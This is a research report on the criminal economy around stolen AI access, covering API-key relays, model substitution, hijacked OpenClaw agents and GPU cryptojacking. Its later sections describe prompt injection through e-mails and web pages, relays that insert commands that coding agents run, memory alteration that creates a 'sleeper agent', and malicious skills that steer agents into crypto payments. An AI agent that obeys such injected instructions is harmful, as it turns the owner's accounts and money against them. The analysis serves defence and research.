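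Almost all of the evidence comes from companies that sell defences. Pillar sells a product that finds exposed AI servers, Unit 42 follows its findings with a list of Palo Alto Networks products, and Blackpanda's case study includes a price comparison for its own subscription. Selling defences gives these companies a reason to publish the most alarming cases, though it does not make the cases false. Vendors' general claims deserve more caution than their specific cases. For example, an engineer at the security company ESET told Tredger that large South African telecoms companies and banks had become primary targets, but admitted that data from the country was limited.

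Investigators also see an unrepresentative group of victims. A company calls in Mandiant or Unit 42 after a large loss, but is unlikely to if a spending limit stopped the thief at $200. Their cases are therefore weak evidence of how common LLMjacking is or what it usually costs.

The number of reports can make the evidence look broader than it is. Dozens of articles about Jet Night could all be based on Google's investigation. Unit 42 and Google both reported a loss of nearly $1 million and found attackers using the same open-source relay software, so they may have described the same theft. Neither company named the victim, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was one theft or two.

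## What buyers of resold AI access receive: test purchases and code studies

A relay's customer gets a key issued by the relay, a balance that shrinks with use, and answers labelled with a model's name. The customer cannot see whose account the relay used or whether the named model wrote the answers. Several research teams have therefore bought access and compared it with the official service. Others have scanned the internet for relays or read the code that runs them. This research has revealed much more about the quality of the access relays sell than about whether it was stolen.

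### Where cheap access comes from

Relays can get cheap inference in several ways, and most of them don't require a stolen key.

| Source | How the seller gets it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys | A thief copies a company's API key | The key's owner |
| Taken-over accounts | A thief uses a subscriber's login session | The subscriber |
| Fake sign-ups | Bots or hired people open accounts to collect free credits | The AI provider or cloud company |
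| Card fraud | Somebody pays with a stolen card, or reverses the payment after using the credit | The bank or the provider |
| Shared subscriptions | Several customers use one flat-fee plan | The provider, if they use more than the fee covers |
| Disclosed resale | A company buys access openly and names its suppliers | The customer |

Some sellers also send requests through other companies' unprotected chatbots. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot into a coding assistant. The chatbot's owner pays for every answer, and Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* describes attackers who resell such access at a discount.

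Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that the discount relay mentioned earlier, which has nearly 900 users, charges 5% to 15% of the official price and openly explains that it buys cloud accounts that come with $100 of promotional credit. Another service claims to use start-up credits, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. A sample answer on its website carried an identifier typical of Google's cloud platform, but Okta found no such identifier when it tested the service. So even a researcher who buys access may be unable to confirm where it comes from.

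Fake sign-ups are evidently common, though it is hard to say how common. The chief executive of the payment company Stripe said that roughly one in six new accounts on some AI platforms appeared fraudulent, according to MEXC's *AI free-trial abuse is becoming a costly problem for startups, Stripe says* (2026). Okta counted more than 105,000 automated attempts to register with one AI video company, from 251 internet addresses. Kirk puts these attempts in a single month of 2026, an average of about 3,500 a day, but Okta's technical report dates them from June 2023 to July 2026, an average of fewer than 100 a day.

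Sharing a subscription needs no fake account. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes sellers who divide one $200 monthly plan among several users. Providers charge much less for a heavily used subscription than for the same amount of pay-per-use access. The blogger gogoduck912 estimates that such a plan is worth thousands of dollars at pay-per-use prices. If it is worth $3,000, a relay can sell all of that access at 90% off, take in $300 and make a profit of $100.

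Shared subscriptions do not explain the lowest prices, however. At 97.8% off, the largest discount in one survey of relays, the same plan would bring in only $66. A relay charging that little needs a cheaper supply or another source of income.

Openly reselling AI access is a large and ordinary business. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month. Tokens are the words and parts of words by which providers measure and bill text. Qian notes that lawful resellers of this kind charge standard rates under agreements with the providers. *Real Money, Fake Models* excludes them from its study of unofficial services, which it defines partly as services that don't document how they reach the provider.

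### How much of the supply is stolen

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), published in June by the fraud-detection company Vectoral, gives the fullest description of how the trade in resold AI access is organised. It divides the trade into four layers. Merchants supply payment cards and accounts registered in bulk. Account pools combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts and replace the ones that providers block. Relays sell access to the pools, handle billing and answer customers' questions. The fourth layer is the customers, who are mostly Chinese developers and small companies.

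Lenhard tracked 49 relays. The cheapest had a median discount of 97.8% from the official list price, and the tenth cheapest had one of 94.1%. Okta found smaller discounts of 70% to 90%, but it compared prices with subscriptions, which are already cheaper than the list price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), or about $55 of usage for each dollar spent. Lenhard converts this to 13 cents of usage per dollar, which would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic. The figure is probably the price of a dollar's usage in yuan, which is about 0.13.

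The methods Lenhard lists are free-trial abuse, reversed payments, stolen and prepaid cards, and unprotected chatbots. The list omits stolen API keys, although the article mentions them elsewhere. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) later described the article as being about "stolen keys and bulk-registered accounts". Willison (2026) identifies one Chinese forum thread as Lenhard's main source. People in the trade are well placed to describe it, but they have reasons to boast about their income and to say little about theft.

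The security company Team Cymru searched for relays and confirmed 10,867 of them over eight days, and the count later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Almost all of these relays ran one of two related open-source programs. The newer program's web page listed 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sold AI access through relays, seven that sold residential proxies and two that sold AI accounts. Relay operators are thus customers of the proxy trade described earlier.

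The count of 80,000 servers does not show how many shops exist, because one seller can run many servers and similar software has lawful uses. Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that companies commonly use such servers to reduce their own AI costs. The traffic is better evidence of use. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one cluster of 304 relays and sent about 14 terabytes in eight days.

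Team Cymru found that the account sellers exploit promotional offers and "possibly" use stolen credentials. Most research on relays requires the same caution, because researchers cannot tell where a service gets its access. A server scan detects software, and a test purchase returns an answer that can be identical whether the relay uses a stolen key or a paid subscription. Google and Unit 42 could link particular relays to theft because they also had victims' records.

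Exposed AI servers are probably a minor source of resold access. Lenhard's company put 14 decoy servers online in October 2026 and received 426,832 requests in four weeks. Most requests just checked what was available, and only about 6% of the addresses that contacted the decoys ever sent a request for a model to generate anything.

Sources also differ on how specialised the trade is. Qian writes that almost nobody runs the whole supply chain, while Lenhard found that many operators run both a pool and a relay. A separate trade in accounts could exist under both descriptions, but a pool operator who also runs the relay does not have to buy from a stranger.

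### Demand from restricted regions

Many customers cannot buy directly from the provider. OpenAI blocked API access from mainland China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. China's rules also prohibit offering an AI service without registration, though Qian reports that most relays ignore this and go unpunished.

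A relay's server is in a permitted country, so these customers need no other way around the block, and the relay accepts Chinese mobile payments from people without a foreign credit card. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that most researchers whose papers used unofficial services worked in China or other places with restricted access.

Half of the 20 relays tested in *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) advertised prices at or above the official price. Customers may choose such a relay for convenience, because it accepts their payment method or offers several companies' models through one account.

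Some demand may come from companies that want to train their own models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. In Team Cymru's data, 17 relays sent 58 times as much data to Anthropic as they received. The researchers said this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. The imbalance could also come from coding agents, which send long files with each request and may receive only a few changed lines. Team Cymru could not read the requests, so it could not tell what caused the imbalance.

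### Whether customers get the model they pay for

*Real Money, Fake Models* searched the public code of papers from two AI conferences in 2024 for unofficial AI services. Of the 92 projects it found that used AI APIs, 21 used at least one unofficial service. The researchers then searched for the same service addresses elsewhere and eventually found 17 services in 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

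The researchers then tested three popular services in depth. They used software that sent chosen questions to 24 endpoints, each offering a particular model through a particular service, and compared the answers with those typical of the official model. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed this test. Another three passed but differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service, while the unofficial services offering it answered only about 37% correctly.

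A failed test does not prove that the seller swapped the model on purpose, because changed settings or an unreliable connection could also affect answers. The paper treats a fingerprint as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof, and only when it matches a specific other model. Qian writes that the researchers audited all 17 services, but the failure rate comes from only three, which they chose partly for their popularity, so it cannot be applied to the whole market.

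Wu and colleagues tested more services and newer models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5). They chose factual questions that the real model answers correctly and several cheaper models get wrong. They asked the official service and each relay the same questions, so a weaker substitute would lower the relay's accuracy.

The test flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the difference could be due to chance. If price had nothing to do with quality, a gap at least this big would appear about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), slightly above the conventional 5% threshold. The result is reasonable evidence that cheap relays are worse, though three of them showed no sign of a worse model.

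When the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six services failed again. But seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model it retested had gained or lost a flag, so a good result is a fairly weak guide to how the same relay will perform a month later.

Wu and colleagues also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At the six relays where they could compare charges with account balances, the charges matched the reported usage exactly. One of these six charged for the unexplained extra tokens.

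The added tokens affect short requests most. Suppose the official price is $5 per million input tokens, and a relay offers 70% off but adds 4,200 tokens to each request. A 1,000-token request would cost 0.5 cents officially and about 0.8 cents through the relay, so the customer would pay more than the official price. A 100,000-token request would cost 50 cents officially and about 16 cents through the relay, which is still nearly 70% off.

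The surplus may be real, because a relay that uses a coding assistant's subscription may have to send the assistant's standard instructions with every request. Sun and colleagues measured these instructions at 1,559 to 8,794 tokens in three assistants. Instructions of that length could explain the smallest surplus, but not one of 60,000 tokens.

Wu and colleagues chose only relays with an English interface, payment by card or PayPal, and a deposit of no more than $15, which excluded Chinese-language shops and those that accept only cryptocurrency. They also sent every request from the United States. The results may therefore make the trade as a whole look better than it is, and they are weak evidence about the shops that investigators have linked to stolen keys.

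### What relays can do with customers' requests

A relay can read and change everything that passes through it. In a chat, a changed answer may only be wrong, but an AI agent may act on it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a coding agent runs the commands it receives on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions. The agent cannot distinguish commands from the model from commands inserted by the relay.

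In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues tested 428 relays for this kind of tampering, using agents with tools and credentials. Nine relays altered commands, 17 leaked keys and one stole cryptocurrency, according to besthub.dev's *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services*.

Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious insertions in 3,332 responses. Four of their relays returned requests to use tools when the customer had switched tools off, but none did so in the second round. The two studies differ mainly in what they gave the relays to attack. Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless questions about code and software installation, with no agent that would run the answers and no credentials worth stealing, so their tests would have missed a relay that attacks only when such targets are present.

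Chance could also explain the difference. If 2.1% of all relays altered commands, the same share as 9 out of 428, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. This is only a rough guide because the two studies chose their relays differently, but finding none among 20 services does not rule out a rate of 2.1%.

Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues examine where relays get their access. The researchers set up their own relay and deliberately leaked a key to it on Chinese forums and Telegram groups. Within days, at least seven other relays had added the key to their supply. This is unusually direct evidence that some relays use keys they have no right to. It is also evidence that relays can collect leaked keys instead of paying a thief for them.

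The customers of those seven relays were then sending their requests through two middlemen, probably without knowing it. In the other experiment, the team put 40 relays with weak passwords online and recorded more than 40,000 unauthorised uses. In 401 of the 440 coding-agent sessions it observed, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking for approval. A malicious relay could easily have got those agents to run a harmful command.

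*KeyPooling* describes a privacy problem that affects honest relays too. Providers keep the processed form of a long prompt for a while, charge less when the same text arrives again, and report how much they reused. They normally keep a separate store for each account. But a relay may send hundreds of customers' requests through one account, so a customer who submits a document can tell from the reported reuse whether another customer recently submitted the same one.

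Sun and colleagues tested five open-source relay programs with OpenAI and Anthropic models. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and all five let one customer detect another's prompts when they shared a credential. On OpenRouter, the researchers used one test account to detect prompts sent from another, and succeeded for 12 of 28 models. Usually an observer can only confirm that someone sent a text the observer already has, and cannot tell who sent it. On one route, however, the researchers recovered eight consecutive pieces of a text they had planted, using a method that had no access to the text.

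Pooling keys protects customers from the loss of a single key, but it also puts strangers in the same account. The study identifies this as a risk that buyers cannot detect by checking the quality of the answers.

Relays may earn money by selling records of the requests they handle, since records of coding agents at work are useful for training models. Qian reports claims by Chinese developers that the real profit lies in these sales, but found no confirmation that operators make them systematically. Such income could allow a relay to sell access below cost. The security company SOCRadar points to public collections of Claude's reasoning that appear to come from relay records, but their origin is uncertain.

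### Why people keep buying

The trade in resold AI access has lasted, although by Akerlof's lemons argument, good sellers should leave a market when buyers cannot judge quality. The ten busiest relays on Lenhard's list together attracted 3.6 million visits a month, according to an extract skybrian published in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*.

A heavily discounted relay can save customers money even if it cheats on many requests. Suppose it charges 10% of the official price and sends only half of the requests to the real model. If the customer can recognise and discard the bad answers, each genuine answer costs 20% of the official price. At that discount, the relay remains cheaper as long as more than one request in ten reaches the real model. A programmer can check answers by running the code, but someone asking a medical question may not recognise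 a wrong answer.

Customers can also get some warning of bad service from websites that compare relays' prices and availability, and from independent services that test for swapped models. Wu and colleagues found that public descriptions of such tests lacked the information needed to judge the tests' accuracy. Even a crude test may discourage the most obvious cheating, though a relay that detects the test can send those requests to the real model.

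Good sellers also have less reason to leave the market than owners of good used cars do. A car's owner can keep driving it, but a relay operator with a pool of promotional accounts has no comparable use for thousands of dollars of expiring credit. For a customer in a restricted region, the alternative to a doubtful relay may be a weaker model or no access at all, rather than the official service.

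### How other sources limit the price of a stolen key

A relay operator will not pay more for a stolen key than the same inference costs elsewhere, and alternatives seem to be multiplying. Hou and colleagues found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI companies' websites and apps so that other software can call it like a paid API. The projects drew on 64 AI services in total, and just over half of the projects used at least one of the DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT chat websites. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

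Most of the projects (93.0%) dated from 2026. This suggests very fast growth, but the search missed any projects that were no longer online. The figures also count code projects, not sellers, and many projects may serve only the person who wrote them. Only 19.1% of the routes that Hou and colleagues traced could choose or rotate between accounts, which a large relay would need to do to get around each account's limit. Ten projects had received 89.0% of all the stars, GitHub's form of approval, so a few programs probably account for most of the use.

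Such competition also reduces what thieves can earn. In the earlier illustration, a relay selling at 60% off made $800 from a key that gave access to $2,000 of inference. If rivals using free credits charge 5% to 15% of the official price, the relay must match them and can earn only $100 to $300. At the largest discount on Lenhard's list, it would earn $44. Even if the relay had no costs of its own, it could pay the thief no more than these sums.

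Cheap open-weight models have a similar effect. Some customers will knowingly choose one, for example by buying the heavily discounted GLM access that Bitsight found. Others may unknowingly receive one, because a relay that swaps models needs fewer keys to serve the same number of customers. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes five ways criminals obtain AI, including leaked keys, free public services and criminal chatbots sold on forums.

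Stolen keys have an advantage because a company's key can have a very high spending limit. Thieves have run up nearly $1 million on a single organisation's access, and a relay would need 10,000 accounts with $100 of credit each to supply as much. But the owner of a stolen account may notice and cancel it. One seller told Okta that a newly created account, at $40, was better than a hacked one for this reason. The seller turned out to be a known fraudster, and the promised paid membership was a ruse, but the seller still expected buyers to care how long access lasts.

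In 2026 Google found that underground prices for AI accounts had risen despite competition, which may mean that demand grew faster than supply. Providers are also making fake sign-ups harder. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for official identification and a live photograph, and Qian describes middlemen who recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks. If these checks make fake accounts more expensive, relays will be willing to pay more for stolen keys.

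## Compromised AI agents: evidence from a sale listing, malware logs and experiments

A stolen key lets its buyer use a model, while a hijacked AI agent may also come with its owner's other passwords, notes about the owner's life and work, and permission to act in the owner's name. In February 2026, someone on BreachForums offered all of this for $25,000. Cato Networks, the security company that found the advertisement, reported no sale. Most other evidence about hijacked agents concerns theft rather than trade.

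Much of the evidence involves OpenClaw, a free AI agent launched in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* illustrates its appeal with the example of an owner who opens a laptop on Monday and finds that the assistant has tidied a server, answered some e-mails and booked a restaurant table. To do this, the agent needs access to the server, the mailbox and the calendar.

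### What a buyer would be paying for

The agent's stored credentials are the easiest part to sell, because a buyer can copy them and they work until somebody cancels them. An agent also keeps many of them in one place. Security tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that outsiders who reach a badly configured OpenClaw control page can read every credential the agent uses (Krebs on Security, 2026). But a thief who already controls the computer could get most of the same passwords from the browser. Copied login sessions don't always work elsewhere, because some companies accept connections only from approved internet addresses and Google Chrome can now tie a session to one device, according to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026).

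The agent's memory, meaning its saved notes and conversations, is just as easy to copy, and some of it never expires. In Okta's study of logs from 5,871 infected machines, 17.7% of 44,791 login tokens of one common type contained readable personal details, such as a name, phone number or e-mail address, which a fraudster could still use after the token had stopped working. An agent's memory can hold far more, including details of the victim's family, customers and plans. An intruder could find much of this in the victim's files, so the memory mainly saves the intruder time.

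An agent's standing authority to act is harder to hand over to a buyer. The agent may be able to send messages, change files or make payments without asking each time. To use that authority, however, the buyer needs a working connection to the agent or to the accounts it uses, and the owner can cut off either one. On a personal computer, this authority adds fairly little because an intruder can usually open the owner's accounts directly. It is worth much more when the agent can reach systems that the hijacked computer cannot.

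### The BreachForums listing

*When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor* (Simonovich, 2026) describes an advertisement posted on 22 February 2026. The seller offered full control of a computer belonging to the chief executive of a British industrial automation company. The offer also included the company's database and website, and the executive's OpenClaw assistant with its saved conversations, its control-panel login and the keys to a share-trading account. The seller said the executive was chatting to the assistant at the time.

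Simonovich argues that the assistant was the most valuable part of the sale, because it had already gathered information that an intruder might spend weeks looking for. But he also notes that OpenClaw keeps its notes and keys in unencrypted files, so anyone with full control of the computer has them too. Someone who bought ordinary access to this computer would have got the assistant at no extra cost. The seller asked one price for everything, so the listing doesn't show how much the assistant added to the price.

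The price was very high for this victim, a company with 11 to 50 employees and about £800,000 in assets. Two of the forum surveys described earlier found a median asking price of $1,000 for access to a company. A ransomware affiliate would probably have lost money buying this access. By Chainalysis's figures for 2025, about 28% of victims paid, and the median payment was $59,556. An affiliate who kept 80% could expect roughly $13,000 from a typical attack (0.28 × $59,556 × 0.8). This estimate is crude because a few huge ransoms pull the average well above the median, but a firm this small was unlikely to pay one of those. A fraudster might have made more from the trading account, depending on how much was in it.

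Buyers also had little reason to trust the seller, who had joined the forum that month, written ten posts and had a reputation score of zero. The seller described the victim company in enough detail that it might have recognised itself. VentureBeat says a security team discovered the breach but not when. If the team discovered it before anyone paid, the seller probably had little left to deliver beyond copied data. VentureBeat also writes as if the agent had been sold, but its evidence is the same advertisement.

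Neither Sophos's survey of criminal forums nor Pogorelec's account of a Bitsight study describes other sellers of hijacked agents. Sophos reports offers of AI keys and shared accounts in early 2026, along with more advertisements seeking specialists who can put AI to criminal use. Bitsight studied 16 forums and found that mentions of AI agents, attacks that redirect them and a common standard for connecting them to tools rose by 67% between February and August 2026. Pogorelec's account also includes a hacker who used a browser agent to break into a company's online workspace.

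InfoStealers (2026), a website run by the security company Hudson Rock, announced on 1 February that a black market for agents had appeared that day. The black market site was too new to be evidence of regular trade. None of these sources would include private sales, which is how economic theory predicted goods like this would be sold. There is therefore very little public evidence that a trade exists, mainly one asking price from an unproven seller.

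### What infostealers take from agents

Hudson Rock has also found an agent's files in the data stolen from an infected computer. They included an access token for the victim's OpenClaw agent, a private key that identified the victim's device, and memory files that probably contained private messages and records of daily activities. The theft did not necessarily give the thief control of the agent, because the token would work from elsewhere only if the victim had left the agent reachable over the internet.

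The malware was probably a version of Vidar, an infostealer that criminals have used since 2018, according to The Hacker News (2026). It had no module for OpenClaw and had collected the files while searching broadly for anything that looked sensitive. Hudson Rock expected malware developers to add such modules soon.

By October 2026, some infostealers were deliberately targeting AI tools. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that new versions of a program called Aoki copy keys and tokens from Claude, Codex, Cursor and other coding assistants, which earlier versions did not target. Symantec, the security company that analysed Aoki, warned that the tokens can also open code repositories and cloud services connected to the account. About a week later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero,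 2026) described a similar program called Aokigahara, which Check Point had found. The names and targets are similar enough that both companies may have analysed the same malware.

AI secrets are still a small part of what infostealers collect. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that AI platforms accounted for about 5% of the stolen keys and tokens in one dataset, compared with 46% for Amazon's cloud service. Most of that 5% consisted of OpenAI API keys, so the figure is weak evidence about agents. Thieves who take over AI accounts may also want only the model. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (Arntz, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic that thieves use stolen Claude sessions to consume usage at the victim's expense.

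An agent's memory may also be less special than Simonovich's argument suggests, because criminals can now use AI to summarize a victim who has no agent. Markovic describes a $10 listing for a computer at a Canadian eye clinic, with an AI-written description saying that the clinic probably used the computer at its front desk. Hudson Rock, which found the market, has not confirmed any purchases there. Sims (2026), in *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims*, describes malware that evaluates data ranging from passwords to food-delivery receipts. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude*, which is probably about the same program, reports that the malware ranks a victim's assets by value.

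If such summaries are cheap, buyers have less reason to pay a large premium for an agent's notes. The notes would still be valuable if they contained things the owner had told only the agent.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A theft in August 2025 shows how valuable an AI agent's access can be when it extends beyond one computer. The theft involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Businesses had connected Drift to their accounts on other services, including customer databases hosted by Salesforce. Each connection used an access token, which lets one service use another without a password.

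A group that Google tracks as UNC6395 stole these tokens and used them to copy data from Salesforce customers between 8 August and at least 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected. On 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) warned in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the group had also taken tokens for Drift's e-mail connection. They advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in the service as potentially stolen.

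The thieves took the chat agent's tokens and went straight to the databases, without needing to control what the agent said or did. *Google warns UNC6395 stole data via Salesforce integrations* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that they found Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake there. IT Pro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data* reports that Google's investigators judged collecting credentials to be the group's main aim. This fits the earlier prediction that thieves will break an agent into parts that are easier to use or sell.

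These accounts describe no sale of the Drift tokens. Buying them would have been risky, because so many victims depended on the same supplier. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's access, which made all the stolen connections worthless at once. The credentials the thieves copied from the databases could keep working after that, because each victim had to find and cancel its own.

### Why counts of exposed agents differ

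Stories about hijacked agents often cite the number of OpenClaw agents that are exposed, meaning that strangers can reach them over the internet, but the published counts differ enormously. The highest early count in the table comes from a secondary source, VPN Central's *Hacking Groups Target OpenClaw AI Framework in Mass Attacks*. Several others come from VentureBeat's interview with Etay Maor of Cato Networks.

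| Source | Date | Agents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maor, via VentureBeat | First week after release | About 6,300 | Reachable over the internet |
| VPN Central | By 18 February 2026 | Over 312,000 | Reachable, found with Shodan |
| Simonovich | 25 February 2026 | Over 45,000 | Reachable, found with Shodan |
| SecurityScorecard, via Simonovich | 25 February 2026 | 15,200 | Open to known flaws that let an intruder run commands |
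| Maor, via VentureBeat | Week before 24 March 2026 | 230,000 | Reachable |
| Maor, via VentureBeat | 24 March 2026 | Almost 500,000 | Reachable, found with Censys |

OpenClaw's rapid spread explains some of the increase, but not why a count of 312,000 came a week before a count of 45,000, both from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The searches were probably different. A search for any machine that responds like OpenClaw in one respect will find more than a search for its control page. Totals can also include machines that have gone offline, several addresses for the same machine, or researchers' decoys.

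A reachable agent may have a password and the latest security updates, so it has not necessarily been broken into. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* concerned a serious flaw that became public on 3 February 2026. Researchers had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of an agent, but no widespread exploitation had been confirmed at the time.

Some reports blur the distinction between exposed and compromised agents. Simonovich cites a Bitsight count of more than 30,000 "actively compromised" agents, while VentureBeat gives the same figure for exposed agents with security risks. VentureBeat's description is more plausible, because an internet scan can find a reachable agent but usually can't tell whether an intruder controls it.

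### Prompt injection

An attacker can redirect an agent without breaking into its computer or stealing its tokens. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into a web page, e-mail or document that the agent will read while working for its owner. The model receives this text along with the owner's request, and may follow the attacker's instructions as if they came from the owner. An agent that is summarising the day's e-mails might, for example, forward one of them to a stranger. (A dishonest relay can get a similar result by changing the model's answers on their way to the agent.)

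Defences against such attacks are patchy. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources from before the end of July 2026 and identified 284 distinct attacks on AI agents, with prompt injection as one broad class. It also found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular defence to a particular attack. Researchers had directly tested the defence in only 278 of these cases (42%), and strong protection was uncommon. These figures don't measure how often attackers succeed against a typical agent.

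Even a fairly high success rate might not make a hijacked agent worth selling. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent follows each malicious instruction 80% of the time and that paying a false invoice takes five instructions. If each succeeds or fails independently, all five will succeed only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The attacker's influence may also end when the agent finishes its task or the owner starts a new conversation, possibly before the seller finds a buyer. It makes more sense for the attacker to put the whole request into the original text and take the money or data immediately.

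This argument is weaker if the attacker can change the agent's memory. Truong-Le and colleagues note that false entries can persist across sessions and influence decisions much later. InfoStealers warned in February that someone who altered OpenClaw's memory files could create a "sleeper agent" that the owner would still trust. A seller could then offer control that lasts beyond a single task. But the buyer would have to trust the seller's claim that the altered memory still worked, and the owner might erase it without noticing the attack.

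### Could criminals rent out fleets of agents?

Malicious add-ons can give an attacker lasting influence over many agents at once. OpenClaw's users can extend it with add-ons, called skills, from a marketplace named ClawHub. In early February 2026, anyone with an account at least a week old on the code-hosting site GitHub could publish a skill without a code review, according to Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*. The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills in its first audit and 824 by the middle of the month. Another company, Bitdefender, estimated that about 17% of the skills it examined from the first few weeks were malicious.

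Many of these add-ons installed infostealers, so their makers were in the established business of stealing passwords and used the agent only to deliver the malware. Pogorelec describes similar bait in a campaign of about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub projects, more than 800 of which posed as agent add-ons or connectors. Intel 471 found a fake OpenClaw website in March that tricked visitors into installing an infostealer.

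ClawHub introduced automatic screening after the first wave, but Unit 42 still found five harmful add-ons that the marketplace had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two of them made money from the agents themselves:

- One add-on gave advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It collected a list of about 60 products from its maker's website and recommended them through links that paid the maker a commission. The maker could change the list at any time after the user had installed the add-on.
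- The other got agents to pay cryptocurrency into its maker's wallet for the launch of a new coin. The maker would buy the coin first, at the lowest price, and could later sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' coordinated activity for genuine demand.

Both makers had continuing influence over every agent that ran the add-on, which is what a botnet operator needs. But Unit 42 describes them using that influence for their own profit, not renting it to anyone. Unit 42 does not say how many agents took part or how much the makers earned.

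A large fleet would make unreliable control less of a problem. If 5,000 agents each followed an instruction only 20% of the time, about 1,000 would carry it out. A customer who wanted 1,000 messages sent would not care which agents sent them, just as a relay's customer does not care which key is billed for an answer.

It is uncertain whether such fleets already work as botnets. *OpenClaw or Open Botnet?* (guofei, 2026), from Texas A&M University, warned that criminals could use compromised agents in this way. DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* claims that they already do, mainly to copy prices and product listings from travel and retail websites. DataDome, which sells protection against such traffic, identified OpenClaw servers by their technical characteristics and looked for them among visitors to its customers' sites. This is evidence that OpenClaw servers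 sent unwanted traffic, but not that anyone had hijacked them. Most were on cheap cloud services, where, as DataDome notes, attackers can easily set up their own. DataDome does not report anyone renting the network.

A fleet built on add-ons might be difficult to remove completely. The OpenClaw project deleted all five add-ons and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them. But according to VentureBeat, there was no central way to update or switch off agents on users' computers, so copies already installed could remain in place. The operator's influence would be easier to interrupt, because the financial-advice add-on got its instructions from a single website.

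An operator would also have to offer something that customers couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. Infected television boxes already provide disguised internet connections, and relays provide cheap inference. A fleet of agents could add the ability to act through thousands of people's accounts. That ability varies too much from owner to owner to make a standard product, except for simple actions that most agents can perform, such as sending a message or recommending something to buy. The maker of the financial-advice add-on could have run a rental business in hijacked agents, without giving customers access to them, by selling other fraudsters places on its list of products.

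## Hijacked GPU clusters: evidence from intrusions and cost calculations

Economic theory predicted that thieves would mostly use hijacked GPU clusters themselves. In the best-documented intrusions they did, usually to mine cryptocurrency.

Thieves get GPUs in two ways. Some take over a cluster that a company already runs, often through controls left open to the internet. The company already pays for these machines, so the theft may not raise its bill, though it may slow the company's own work. Others use stolen cloud credentials to create new machines on the victim's account. This works even if the victim has never used a GPU, but the bill starts rising immediately.

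### From mining to AI clusters

Cryptojacking, or secretly mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers, is the older pattern. Mining software earns small payments for performing calculations that help run a cryptocurrency. The attacker needs no customers, and the software can start automatically. In 2021 Google found miners on 86% of the hacked cloud machines it studied, according to ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* (2021). On 58% of the machines, the miner was running within 22 seconds of the break-in, so Google concluded that the attacks were automated with scripts.

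Google Cloud's *H1 2025 Threat Horizons Report* (2025) describes a more ambitious group, TRIPLESTRENGTH, which Google had been trying to disrupt since 2023. The group got at least some of its cloud logins from infostealer logs and used them to create machines for mining. Later it took over victims' billing arrangements to create larger machines. It had mining software for GPUs and ordinary processors, and Google thinks it chose whichever suited the machine. The report does not give the number of machines with GPUs.

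The ShadowRay attacks took over existing AI clusters by exploiting Ray, a free program that spreads AI work across many linked computers. Ray's developers intended it for closed networks, and anyone who can reach an unprotected cluster can run programs on it. The security company Oligo described the first attacks in March 2024, when intruders had already used thousands of exposed Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data.

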